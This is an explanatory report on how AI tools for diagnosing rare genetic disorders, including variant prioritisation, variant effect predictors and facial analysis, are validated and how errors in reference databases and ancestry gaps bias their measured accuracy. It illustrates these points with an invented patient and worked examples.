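# Validation and bias in AI diagnosis of rare genetic disorders

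## How is a rare genetic disorder diagnosed, and where does AI come in?

A rare disease, by the European definition, affects fewer than 5 in every 10,000 people. There are more than 6,000 such diseases, according to *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024), and about 300 million people worldwide live with one. Roughly 72% of rare diseases are genetic, and many of those are monogenic, meaning that a fault in a single gene is enough to cause them. One faulty copy of the gene is enough to cause a dominant disorder, while a recessive disorder requires two, usually one from each parent. A dominant disorder can also appear in a family with no history of it if the child has a de novo variant, a DNA change that neither parent carries.

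AI tools are now used at nearly every stage of diagnosing these disorders, from the first clinic letter to the final shortlist of suspect DNA variants. Validating a tool means measuring how often it is right, ideally on patients whose data wasn't used to develop it. Bias here mostly means that a tool does worse for some patients, particularly those whose ancestors came from parts of the world with little coverage in genetic databases.

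The first argument for using AI is that diagnosis often takes years. Faye and colleagues surveyed 6,507 patients or their close relatives in 41 European countries and found a mean of 4.7 years between the first symptom and a confirmed diagnosis. The median was about nine months, but a quarter of patients waited more than five years. Nearly all of the delay came after the first medical appointment. About 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis, a category that included doctors dismissing the symptoms or calling them psychological. The analysis covered only people who were eventually diagnosed, so it probably understates the problem.

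Rarity explains much of the delay in diagnosis. According to *Next-generation phenotyping integrated in a national framework for patients with ultrarare disorders* (Schmidt, Danyel and colleagues, 2024), roughly 80% of known rare genetic diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. A country of 60 million would have fewer than 60 patients with each of these diseases, and most doctors will never meet one. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases* summarises a study of 324 patients in Galicia, Spain, where the mean delay was 4.8 years and the main cause was doctors' lack of knowledge or experience of the diseases.

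### From the clinic to a shortlist

Hodan, an invented patient, is three and lives in London. Her parents were born in Somalia. She walked late, speaks few words, has low muscle tone and has had two seizures. Her paediatrician suspects a genetic cause and refers her to a clinical geneticist.

The geneticist turns these observations into codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary that gives each clinical sign a number. Global developmental delay, for example, is HP:0001263, and seizure is HP:0001250. *Using GPT-4 to annotate the severity of all phenotypic abnormalities* reports that the HPO has more than 17,500 terms, with links to over 8,600 diseases. The terms form a hierarchy, so software can recognize that two children with different types of seizure resemble each other. In practice, doctors enter only a few terms. Schmidt and colleagues, who followed 1,577 patients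 through exome sequencing at ten German university hospitals, report an average of five per person. A young child may also not yet show the signs that would identify the disorder. Treccarichi, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, raise this problem for any software that ranks genes by symptoms.

AI is first used to extract information from text. Much of what is known about Hodan is in free-text letters. A language model can convert these into a list of HPO codes, so that nobody has to code them by hand. PhenoTagger and PhenoGPT are two tools built for this. The codes matter in later analysis. *Refining Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) to enable better phenotype-genotype integration*, a study of 111 patients with autoimmune disease, found at least one HPO term missing for 36.9% of them. In a random sample of ten patients, the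 terms also affected how Emedgene, a commercial analysis platform, prioritised the variants.

The clinic may also photograph the patient's face. Many genetic syndromes alter the face in ways that a specialist can recognise, and facial phenotyping software tries to detect these changes in a photograph. Face2Gene returns a ranked list of syndromes. GestaltMatcher converts the face into a string of numbers and finds the diagnosed patients with the most similar numbers, so it can suggest a disorder even when only a handful of cases are known. For the German patients who consented to GestaltMatcher analysis, Schmidt and colleagues could prioritise the sequencing data more efficiently than with clinical features and molecular scores alone.

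A blood sample then goes to the laboratory. Exome sequencing covers the parts of the DNA that code for proteins, 1–2% of the total, and genome sequencing covers nearly all of it. The sequencing machine produces short fragments, software aligns them to a reference genome, and another program lists every place where Hodan's DNA differs. This last program often uses AI too. *AI in Variant Analysis* (2026) lists several examples, including Google's DeepVariant. A genome yields millions of variants. The laboratory ideally also gets samples from both parents, because sequencing the child and both parents (a trio) shows immediately which variants are de novo.

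Simple rules can then remove most of the variants. Tallman, Moutsianas and colleagues (2026), in *Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis*, describe the pipeline that Genomics England ran for the 100,000 Genomes Project, a UK programme that included patients whose rare diseases remained undiagnosed after standard testing. The pipeline kept variants that probably alter a protein and whose pattern in the family fitted the disease. It dropped variants that were too common, with a cut-off of 0.1% of chromosome copies for a dominant disorder and 1% for a recessive one. It then kept only variants in genes on a panel, a list of genes that experts have linked to the patient's type of disease, and checked that the inheritance pattern suited the gene. Clinical scientists reviewed the remaining variants.

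The frequency step rules out variants that are too common to cause the patient's disease. For example, a variant that one healthy person in a hundred carries cannot cause a severe dominant disease that affects one in a million. Laboratories usually check how common a variant is in gnomAD, the Genome Aggregation Database. Version 4 pools data from 807,162 people and is nearly five times larger than the two previous versions combined (gnomAD, 2023). Nearly 138,000 of these people, about 17%, have non-European genetic ancestry. The plan for version 5 is to add 414,830 genomes from All of Us, a US research programme (gnomAD, 2025).

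Suppose four of Hodan's variants remain. One is a previously unreported missense variant, which swaps one amino acid for another, in a gene linked to developmental delay and seizures. A variant effect predictor can help here by giving a score, often between 0 and 1, for how likely the change is to do harm. The oldest clue these tools use is evolutionary conservation. If nearly every mammal has the same amino acid at that position, changing it probably matters. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 174 predictors and found that 64% use conservation, while 35% use features that neural networks have learned from raw protein or DNA sequences. REVEL, from 2016, combines the scores of older predictors. AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, uses protein sequences and what the company's AlphaFold system learned about protein structure.

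Prioritisation pipelines such as Exomiser take the file of variants and the HPO terms and return a ranked list of candidate genes and variants. AI-MARRVEL and Emedgene do a similar job with machine learning. Treccarichi and colleagues contrast conventional filtering, which applies fixed rules one threshold at a time, with trained models, which can weigh frequency, predicted damage and fit with the symptoms together. The 100,000 Genomes pipeline used the older, rule-based approach, although its reviewers could also consult Exomiser.

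The newest diagnostic tools are language models that propose a diagnosis outright. DeepRare, which researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built on the model DeepSeek-V3, takes a description of the patient and returns ranked diagnoses with the reasoning behind them. *AI Models Could Improve Diagnosis and Care for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports that DeepRare's first suggestion was right 64% of the time across nine datasets. Another group gave OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, a general-purpose reasoning model, the genomic data of 376 patients with unsolved cases. After experts judged its proposals and doctors ordered further tests, 18 patients, about 5%, received a confirmed diagnosis.

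### Review: a diagnosis, an uncertain variant, or nothing

Before any of these outputs can lead to a diagnosis, a clinical scientist classifies each variant on the shortlist under the ACMG/AMP criteria, which the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published in 2015. The scientist classifies the variant as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. The evidence comes from population frequency, computational prediction, laboratory experiments, inheritance within the family and the patient's own signs, and the criteria give each piece a strength.

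Laboratories increasingly convert those strengths into points. In teaching slides from Mayo Clinic (2026), supporting evidence that a variant is harmful adds 1 point, moderate evidence 2, strong evidence 4 and very strong evidence 8, while evidence that it is harmless subtracts points. A variant is classified as pathogenic with a total of 10 or more, likely pathogenic with 6 to 9, a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) with 0 to 5, and likely benign or benign with a total below 0.

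Hodan's missense variant is absent from gnomAD, which might earn 1 point. Its high score from the predictor adds another point under PP3, the code for computational evidence of harm (where to set the threshold is a separate problem). If both parents gave samples and neither carries the variant, the laboratory may count that as strong evidence and add 4 points. The total of 6 would make the variant likely pathogenic and give Hodan a diagnosis. If her father could not give a sample, the total would stay at 2 and the variant would be classified as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS).

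Rigobello, Driver and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Diagnostic yield of genome sequencing for children with intellectual disability*, a retrospective study of 666 children with intellectual disability or developmental delay. Results were indeterminate for 33.7% of children tested without a relative's DNA for comparison, against 14.0% of those tested in trios. Overall, 31.1% of the children had a positive result, 18.0% an indeterminate one and 50.9% a negative one. Most of the authors work at the laboratory that sells the test, but the yield is similar to the 32% in the German study and the 30.6% among 12,737 patients in a French national programme, cited in *Short-read genome sequencing at population scale*. The most likely outcome for a child like Hodan is therefore no answer. This is hard on families, and it also makes AI tools difficult to test, because an unsolved case has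 no known diagnosis to check the tool's answer against.

A VUS is any variant with a 10% to 90% probability of causing disease, and about a third of multigene panel reports contain at least one, according to Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*. When laboratories reclassify a VUS, they move it towards benign in 75 to 95% of cases. Some laboratories already split the category into low, middle and high, and a coming revision of the criteria, still in draft, will make that split standard. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues had a panel of expert laboratories apply the draft to 30 variants, all using the same evidence. For 28 of the 30, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was harmful,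 harmless or uncertain.

Once a laboratory has classified a variant, it can submit the classification to ClinVar, a public archive hosted by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. ClinVar holds over 4 million distinct variants, and Mighton and colleagues note that for 78% of them, only one laboratory has submitted a classification. The next laboratory that finds Hodan's variant will check ClinVar. Software developers also use ClinVar to train and test predictors, so errors in its labels can affect both the predictors and the estimates of their accuracy.

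### What an ancestry group is

Ancestry affects the diagnostic pathway mainly through the frequency filter. Populations that went through a bottleneck or long isolation have some variants that are common among them but very rare elsewhere. gnomAD (2023) gives the example of a Finnish disease variant that is 50 times more frequent in Finns than in other Europeans. The database therefore lists frequencies by ancestry group as well as overall. Suppose a variant is on 300 of the 75,000 chromosomes in one group and on none of the roughly 1.5 million others. Its overall frequency is about 0.02%, low enough to pass a 0.1% cut-off. Its frequency within the group is 0.4%, so a filter that uses the highest group frequency removes it.

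The grouping is based on DNA. Principal component analysis reduces differences at many thousands of positions to a few axes, so that people with similar DNA land near one another. A classifier is then trained on samples that already have a label, such as "Finnish" or "South Asian", and assigns other people to the group they match most closely. Version 4 of gnomAD has nine such groups, and 31,256 people fit none of them.

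Hodan would probably fall into gnomAD's "African/African American" group, together with people of mostly West African descent. Tallman and colleagues used a different reference panel, 21 groups from the UK Biobank research cohort, which they merged into eight while keeping East, West and North African separate. With the same DNA, she would be classified as East African there.

Geneticists call genetic ancestry groups a simplification because ancestry varies continuously and people choose where to draw the boundaries. The clusters also depend on who is in the dataset, since a population with too few samples won't form its own. People within a group also differ. Many people in gnomAD's African/African American group have both African and European ancestors, so gnomAD (2024) has begun to split that group's variant frequencies by the continental origin of each stretch of DNA. In *Genetic similarity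 versus genetic ancestry groups as sample descriptors in human genetics*, Coop (2022) would drop the term "genetic ancestry group" for most purposes and state which reference samples a person's DNA resembles. This wording is more accurate, but most clinical studies have kept the old term.

Race and ethnicity are both distinct from genetic ancestry. Race is a social classification, and the National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) advises researchers never to use it as a stand-in for genetic variation or as a basis for ancestry labels. Self-reported ethnicity records how people identify, often by culture or family origin. Hodan's mother and a Nigerian family might both tick "African" on a hospital form, but the variants common in their populations can differ considerably. A study that groups patients by their answers on the form is therefore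 comparing different sets of people from one that groups them by DNA.

### Four ways to score a tool

Top-k accuracy suits tools that return a ranked list. If a facial analysis tool ranks the right syndrome first for 90 of 200 patients with known syndromes, and in the first five for 140, its top-1 accuracy is 45% and its top-5 accuracy is 70%. DeepRare's 64% is a top-1 figure, so it is not comparable with another tool's top-10 accuracy.

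Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a tool flags. If a predictor flags 45 of 50 pathogenic variants, its sensitivity is 90%.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged variants that are truly pathogenic. Suppose the same predictor also flags 95 of the 950 harmless variants. It has then flagged 140 variants, 45 of them correctly, for a PPV of 32%. If half of the 1,000 variants were pathogenic and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag 450 pathogenic variants and 50 harmless ones. The PPV would rise to 90%, even though the predictor had not improved. Comparing PPV between two groups of patients can therefore mislead if a larger share of one group's variants is harmless.

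Both measures also depend on knowing which variants cause disease. Tallman and colleagues carefully define PPV as the share of shortlisted variants that clinical scientists recorded as diagnostic, and sensitivity as the share of recorded diagnostic variants that the pipeline had shortlisted. Neither measure counts disease-causing variants that nobody found.

AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen pathogenic variant above a randomly chosen benign one. Suppose three pathogenic variants score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The pathogenic variant scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if a tool scored every variant from one ancestry group 0.2 too high, the AUC within that group would not change. But with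 a cut-off of 0.6, the benign variant that should score 0.5 would score 0.7 and be flagged as possibly pathogenic.

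## What counts as the right answer when few people have the disease?

All four measures compare a tool's output with an accepted answer, which can be wrong. In the last example, the AUC was 0.89 because one variant labeled pathogenic scored 0.4, below a benign variant that scored 0.5. If new evidence shows that the variant scoring 0.4 is benign, the two remaining pathogenic variants outscore all four benign ones, and the AUC rises to 1 without any change in the tool's scores.

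Researchers who study a common disease can tolerate a few labeling errors, but for a disorder known from a few dozen patients, the label on a variant may be based on evidence from a single family.

### Where the labels come from

Evaluators usually test prioritisation pipelines against molecular diagnoses. A clinical scientist has already identified the variant that explains a patient's disease, and the tool has to find it again. The variant classifications in patients' records can go out of date. *Imprecision medicine*, a review of 5,158 patients' records at academic medical centres, compared these classifications with ClinVar and found at least 1.6% outdated. In 26 instances the laboratory had updated ClinVar but nobody had told the patient.

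Developers of variant effect predictors mostly use databases as ground truth. Bulloni and colleagues describe ClinVar as the field's standard. More than 93% of its submissions come from clinical laboratories, which typically apply standard criteria. The other large source is the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), a commercial product whose staff collect disease variants from published papers. They mark each variant DM, for disease-causing, or DM? if there is more doubt. They don't record variants that papers report as benign or uncertain, and their stated policy is "to err on the side of inclusion".

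A label can be wrong even when the laboratory followed the rules. "Likely pathogenic" means a 90% chance that the variant causes disease, and "pathogenic" means 99%, so a test set of 1,000 likely pathogenic variants could contain 100 harmless ones. ClinVar gives each classification up to four stars for how thoroughly people have reviewed it, not for how likely the variant is to cause disease. For example, if several laboratories apply the criteria and agree that a variant is uncertain, it gets two stars as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS).

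Some database entries originate from a case report, which can be very weak evidence. Sharo, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*, trace one example in the gene *MMAB*. Articles from 2002 and 2006 described two patients with a form of methylmalonic acidaemia, a severe metabolic disease of newborns. Both patients had the same three variants in the gene. One of these variants was absent from the healthy controls, whose ancestry the articles did not report. It entered ClinVar as pathogenic in 2016.

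That variant turned out to be on about 1% of chromosome copies in people of African ancestry. If two copies caused the disease, about 1 in 10,000 people of African ancestry (0.01 × 0.01) would have it. The disease actually occurs in fewer than 1 in 50,000 births, with no sign of a higher rate in this group. Two laboratories have since called the variant benign.

Expert panels are a stronger check, but they cover few genes. ClinGen, a programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health, recruits specialists to write rules for particular genes and settle disputed variants. Riggs (2026) counts 76 variant panels, 40 of them fully approved, while more than 3,000 genes are linked to single-gene disorders. A panel can change many labels. *Development of RS1-specific ACMG/AMP variant classification criteria with pilot variant curation* reports that new rules for *RS1*, a gene behind an inherited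 retinal disease, changed the ClinVar classification of 21 of 47 variants. Most changes were small, such as from likely pathogenic to pathogenic, but two variants went from likely pathogenic to uncertain.

Experts can also apply the same rules to the same evidence and still doubt the result. In the pilot by Biesecker and colleagues, the organisers asked curators whether they agreed with the class assigned to each variant. The curators were unanimous on 6 of the 30 variants, and only one or two dissented on another 14.

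### How often laboratories disagree or change their minds

Lazareva, Barbitoff and colleagues (2024), in *Major Causes of Conflicting Interpretations of Variant Pathogenicity in Rare Disease*, followed ClinVar from April 2018 to April 2024. Of 2,296,245 variants in genes linked to inherited disorders, 131,092 (5.7%) had conflicting classifications at least once. ClinVar counts a conflict only if laboratories differ on whether a variant is harmful, uncertain or harmless, so a disagreement between "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic" doesn't count. Most of the conflicts began with a variant first classified as being of uncertain significance, and only 6.4% began with one first called pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

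The 5.7% understates disagreement, because nobody can disagree about a variant until a second laboratory has classified it. Mighton and colleagues found that only 22% of variants have more than one submitter. If all the conflicts are among these variants, about a quarter of them are in conflict. This estimate is rough because the two counts differ in date and in the genes they cover, but it falls within the 10–40% range for disagreement between laboratories given in *Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Narrower definitions of disagreement produce lower figures. For epilepsy, *Assessment of Interlaboratory Variation in the Interpretation of Genomic Test Results* found a clinically substantial conflict in 3.2% of variants reported by more than one laboratory.

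Conflict rates also vary by gene. In December 2025, ClinVar listed 10,810 variants in three cholesterol genes, and 1,236 (11%) had conflicting classifications, according to *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype*. For one of the genes, *APOB*, submitters had wrongly linked more than 60% of variants to both high and low cholesterol. A tool that has to name the disease would therefore have two opposite "right" answers for the same variant.

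Some conflicts persist only because nobody has withdrawn an old entry, which Sharo and colleagues call a "zombie" classification. One variant in the gene *ASS1* had five benign or likely benign classifications and one older "uncertain" classification from 2017, and ClinVar still listed it as conflicting. ClinGen now asks laboratories to update such entries within 60 days and flags any that remain, which excludes them from the overall classification. *ClinGen Curation of ClinVar* reports that reviewers flagged 4,020 records on 3,285 variants in the first year, which resolved 82% of the conflicting variants. Two teams that download ClinVar a year apart may therefore test the same tool against different answers.

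Yuya Kobayashi, a scientist at the testing company Invitae, gives more reassuring figures in The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification*. The company reviewed eight years of its own classifications, covering more than two million variants. New data confirmed its "likely pathogenic" and "likely benign" calls 99.9% of the time, and only about 0.06% of reclassifications changed a result from harmful to harmless or vice versa. This is good evidence that one large laboratory rarely contradicts itself, but weaker evidence that the labels are true, because a mistaken call can survive for years if no new data arrive. Machine learning applied to existing data was the most common reason for reclassifying a VUS, so some labels used to test AI come partly from AI.

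About nine in ten of Invitae's VUS had not changed. Elsewhere, the share that changes depends heavily on who re-reviews them. *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* found that laboratories had reclassified 7.4% of VUS in cancer genes, and cites rates from 6.9% to 66% in projects that set out to re-review them. The choice of variants matters too. Reclassified VUS usually move towards benign, but of the 258 that the Greenwood Genetic Center reviewed on request, 45 moved up to pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 27 moved down (*Impact of Variant Reclassification*), probably because doctors asked about variants they already suspected.

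### Harmless variants reported as a cause of heart disease

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is a thickening of the heart muscle that affects about 1 person in 500 and can kill young athletes. *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai, Funke and colleagues, 2016) examined 94 variants that HGMD listed as causes of the disease and that also appeared in DNA from 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans. Five of the variants accounted for about three-quarters of the carriers. Each of the five was found on 1.5% to 14.9% of chromosome copies among Black Americans, compared with 0.01% to 1.5% among white Americans. More than a quarter of Black Americans carried the most common variant, far too many for it to be a serious cause of such a rare disease. The combined frequency of the other 89 variants did not differ significantly between the groups.

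The team then searched the records of a genetic testing laboratory in Boston. Between 2005 and 2007, seven patients had received reports that listed one of two of these variants as pathogenic or presumed pathogenic. Five were of African ancestry, and the records did not give the ancestry of the other two. Six more patients had reports that listed one of the two variants as uncertain or debated. The laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign.

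Nine of these 13 patients had a clinical diagnosis of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Their doctors were right about the disease, but the variant was not its cause. An evaluator using these records in 2007 would have fairly marked a language model correct for naming the disease, but would also have marked a variant effect predictor wrong for correctly scoring the variant as harmless.

The error came from the choice of healthy controls. French researchers had found one of the variants, G278E in the gene *MYBPC3*, in a study of 197 patients and 100 controls. Most of the patients were of European origin, but some had African ancestry. If a variant has allele frequency f, the chance of seeing it at least once in n people is 1 − (1 − f)²ⁿ, because each person has two copies of the chromosome. G278E has a frequency of 0.000122 in white Americans, so the chance of seeing it in 100 white American controls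 is about 2%, and it would almost certainly look like a variant that only patients have. In Black Americans the frequency is 0.0157, and the chance of seeing it in 100 controls is 96%.

Manrai and colleagues calculated that 200 controls, even with only 20 of them Black, would have given a 50% chance of ruling out the variant as a cause. Guidelines at the time generally recommended controls of the same ancestry as the patients. The team argues that insisting on this can delay a correction when the matching is imperfect, and that if a variant is common in any healthy population, that should count against its being a cause.

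A Black patient was also more likely to have a variant that European controls could not rule out. A comparison of 61 Black and 85 white Americans found 66 variable sites in *MYBPC3* only in the Black group and 15 only in the white group.

A wrong label also affects the family. Relatives who carry the harmless variant may have years of heart checks and give up sport. Relatives who don't carry it may be told that they are safe, even though they may have inherited the real cause, which is still unknown. The records did not show whether anyone had recontacted the families. HGMD still listed four of the five variants as disease-causing in 2016.

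### Healthy adults with "disease-causing" genotypes

Sharo and colleagues looked for the same kind of error in 80 genes involved in 48 metabolic disorders for which California screens newborns. Together these disorders affect about 1 in 3,200 people, and many disable or kill untreated children. The team searched the DNA of 2,504 participants in the 1000 Genomes Project, all adults well enough to sign a consent form. Fewer than one of them would be expected to have any of the disorders, so if a database label implied that a participant was affected, the label was probably wrong.

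| Variants counted as disease-causing | People implied to be affected, 2014 | People implied to be affected, 2020 | People per 1,000 listed variants, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar, pathogenic or likely pathogenic | 8 | 1 | 0.22 |
| HGMD, DM only | 37 | 11 | 1.9 |
| HGMD, DM and DM? | 126 | 157 | 25 |

About 26% of the participants had African ancestry. In 2014, 37 participants had DM variants that implied they were affected. Of these, 25 had African ancestry and none had European ancestry. By 2020 this skew was no longer significant, but only because HGMD had moved the variants responsible to the DM? category. With both categories included, people of African ancestry still made up 94 of the 157 people implied to be affected.

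A few variants produced most of this gap, and one accounted for 15 of the 25 people of African ancestry in the 2014 count. Professional guidance from 2018 treats a variant as benign if its frequency exceeds 5% in any continental population, whereas the 2015 rule was generally applied to the overall frequency. Sharo and colleagues removed eight variants by applying the newer rule to the larger HGMD set. The number of people wrongly implied to be affected then fell by 62% for 2020, and no significant ancestry skew remained. Laboratories that check frequencies by group would already discard these variants, but they remain in the data when a developer trains or tests a predictor on unfiltered HGMD entries.

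ClinVar showed no significant skew at any point, but at most nine people were implied to be affected, so the study could have detected only a very large skew. Newborn screening has also made these disorders unusually well studied, so labels for other rare diseases may be worse. The frequency databases have few people from the Middle East, Oceania and much of Africa, so harmless variants that are common there may still look rare. That would include variants common in Somalia, where Hodan's parents were born.

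A label can also go unchallenged because few laboratories have seen the variant. Sharo and colleagues assigned each ClinVar variant to the ancestry group in which it was most frequent. Variants most frequent in Europeans lost a definite classification at about twice the rate of those most frequent in African, East Asian or Latino groups. The researchers suggest this is because more laboratories classify the European variants, which reveals more disagreements. A low conflict rate for African variants is therefore poor evidence that their labels are accurate.

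Later work has found similar problems in HGMD. *GDC*, a 2025 study of a hearing-loss database, reports that its curators reclassified 640 HGMD disease variants as benign or likely benign, 467 of them because they were too common. *The population frequency of predicted pathogenic genetic variants* (2026) covers genes that can cause kidney and urinary tract malformations. Based on HGMD's variants, 1 person in 40 would carry a disease-causing variant in these genes, compared with 1 in 437 based on another database, LOVD. In the median gene, ClinVar had assessments for only 21% of the variants.

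### Causes that nobody reviewed

Healthy adults can reveal false positives, but missed causes are much harder to find. Sharo and colleagues say they could not measure how many were missing from each database. Studies of diagnostic pipelines often have the same problem, known as verification bias.

In routine diagnosis, clinical scientists review only the variants that the pipeline flags. If the pipeline discards the variant that causes the disease, nobody reviews it and the patient remains undiagnosed. An evaluator who later calculates the pipeline's sensitivity from recorded diagnoses therefore does not count the missed variant.

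The bias can reverse a comparison between ancestry groups. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 patients, including 400 with a genetic cause that current sequencing could find. Reviewers correctly confirm every cause that the pipeline flags. Research teams re-examine many of group A's unsolved cases and find half of the causes that the pipeline discarded. Few teams do this for group B, and they find only a tenth.

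| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the pipeline flags | 320 | 240 |
| Causes the pipeline discards | 80 | 160 |
| Discarded causes that researchers later find | 40 | 16 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 360 | 256 |
| Measured sensitivity | 320/360 = 89% | 240/256 = 94% |
| True sensitivity | 320/400 = 80% | 240/400 = 60% |

The pipeline misses twice as many causes in group B as in group A, yet its measured sensitivity is higher in group B. The lower share of patients diagnosed in group B (26%, compared with 36% in group A) is a possible sign of the problem, but it could also arise if fewer patients in group B had a single-gene disorder.

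An evaluator could check for missed causes by drawing a random sample of undiagnosed patients from each group and having experts search their full data without using the pipeline. In this example, a sample of 100 from each group would include about 6 patients with a missed cause in group A and 19 in group B. This check is expensive, and the experts will also miss some causes. Without it, sensitivity is measured only against the diagnoses already made, as in Tallman and colleagues' figures for the 100,000 Genomes Project.

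Verification bias also affects which variants get a label. Mighton and colleagues point out that many disease-causing variants are unique to one family, and that laboratories may be able to gather evidence on such a variant only if they report it when they first find it. Reporting a variant of uncertain significance can lead to tests on the parents or experiments on the protein. If software discards the variant instead, this follow-up doesn't happen, and the variant may never reach ClinVar.

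### Who is missing from the test set

Solved cases do not represent all patients. Bulloni and colleagues note that ClinVar over-represents severe, early-onset disorders and people of European ancestry. Severe childhood disorders are easier to recognise, and their labels are easier to check. In Sharo and colleagues' study, only one person still counted as affected under ClinVar's 2020 classifications. He had a variant in *OTC*, and the disorder linked to that gene can first appear as late as age 44. He was younger than that, so his good health could not show that the label was wrong.

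Several studies suggest that variant databases are still missing many disease-causing variants found in people of non-European ancestry. *Genetic disease risks of under-represented founder populations in New York City* found that groups of European ancestry had significantly more variants listed in ClinVar as pathogenic or likely pathogenic than groups of African ancestry did. *The frequency of pathogenic variation in the All of Us cohort* also found differences by ancestry and attributed them in substantial part to which variants the databases contain. Gaps in the databases are a likelier explanation than people of African ancestry having fewer harmful variants, because the overall burden of disease appears similar across continental groups for the metabolic disorders that Sharo and colleagues studied.

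The databases can therefore list too many false genetic causes for people of African ancestry and too few real ones. A tool that reproduced both errors would score well on a test drawn from the same databases.

Adding data does not necessarily reduce the share of variants that are uncertain. *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* reports that the number of ClinVar variants in 24 cancer genes grew by 52% between March 2022 and March 2024, but the share without enough evidence to call them harmful or harmless stayed at 77%. Mighton and colleagues report that patients from under-represented ancestry groups are more often found to have variants of uncertain significance (VUS), partly because the databases include too few people of similar ancestry for comparison. Once a patient has a VUS, the chance that it is later reclassified may differ less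 between groups. *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry* found that laboratories had reclassified 19% of VUS in white patients at risk of breast cancer, 23% in Black patients and 27% in Asian patients. The differences were not statistically significant, and only 56 of the variants came from Asian patients.

Unsolved patients are the largest missing group, often more than half of a cohort. *Genomics of pediatric cardiomyopathy* describes 528 children with heart muscle disease, 32% of whom had a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in 37 known genes. Re-reviewing uncertain variants helps a little. *The new frontier of newborn screening* cites a study of newborns in which re-review raised the share with a diagnosis from 30.2% to 33.0%.

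Suppose a third of the patients in a cohort are solved, and a tool names the right variant for 60% of them. That is 20% of the whole cohort, and the test doesn't measure how the tool does on the unsolved patients. Evaluators can't treat those patients as healthy controls, because some have a genetic disorder that nobody has found. If evaluators had done this when testing o3 Deep Research, they would have counted all 18 of its confirmed diagnoses as false positives.

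## Does facial analysis work equally well across ancestries?

Facial analysis probably doesn't work equally well across ancestries, but the evidence is limited. In *GestaltMatcher Database*, Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few tests designed to compare ancestry groups. On six disorders that both European and African patients had, GestaltMatcher ranked the right disorder first for 81% of photographs of European patients and 64% of photographs of African patients, though the African figure comes from only 14 photographs. Across all disorders, GestaltMatcher scored higher on the African group, because the two groups had different disorders.

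### How the software compares faces

DeepGestalt, which the company FDNA offers through its Face2Gene service, is a neural network classifier trained on photographs of patients with known syndromes. It scores each new photograph against every syndrome on a fixed list, which originally had up to 216 syndromes, and it cannot suggest a syndrome that is not on the list. It needs many photographs of a syndrome to learn it, and for most ultra-rare disorders, not enough exist.

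GestaltMatcher starts with the same kind of training, on disorders with at least seven patients. Its developers then remove the network's last layer, which predicts the syndrome, and keep the layer before it, which turns a face into a vector of 512 numbers. Faces with similar signs of a syndrome should get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors of diagnosed patients in a "gallery" and ranks them by their distance from the new patient's vector.

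The measure of closeness is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors u and v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Suppose vectors had two numbers instead of 512, and a new patient's vector was (3, 4). A known patient at (4, 3) would be at a distance of 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, and another at (4, −3) would be at a distance of 1. The software would rank the disorder of the patient at (4, 3) higher. If the five closest photographs, from closest to farthest, show patients with disorders A, B, B, C and B, the ranked list is A, B, C.

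Once someone adds one photograph of a patient with a new disorder to the gallery, the software can suggest that disorder without retraining.

Matching is still less reliable for disorders with very few patients. In *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval*, Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues (2026) found that the average distance between photographs of patients with the same disorder was 0.75 for disorders in the training data and 0.80 for disorders outside it, compared with 0.97 for patients with different disorders. In *Two novel cases with PIGQ-CDG*, researchers compared seven photographs of four patients who had the same ultra-rare metabolic disorder with 7,459 photographs of patients with other disorders. None of the seven ranked higher than 43rd among the matches for another of the seven. Many of the closest matches did have related disorders, which could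 still have helped a doctor.

Face2Gene offers one version of GestaltMatcher, and researchers in Bonn develop another on their own database. The two versions use different galleries of reference images, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

### Early tests in Congolese and Colombian patients

Normal faces differ between populations, and so do the signs of a syndrome. For example, upslanting eyes are common in healthy Asian people, but a doctor elsewhere might read them as a sign of a disorder (Lesmann et al.). A network trained mostly on European faces could make the same mistake.

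Lumaka, Cosemans and colleagues (2017), in *Facial dysmorphism is influenced by ethnic background of the patient and of the evaluator*, tested Face2Gene on children with Down syndrome. The software recognised the syndrome in 80% of European children but only 36.8% of Congolese children. Different disorders can't explain this gap, because all the children tested had the same syndrome. After retraining with photographs of African children with and without Down syndrome, the software recognised the syndrome in 94.7% of the African children. The 36.8% and 94.7% figures match 7 and 18 children out of 19, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but a rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

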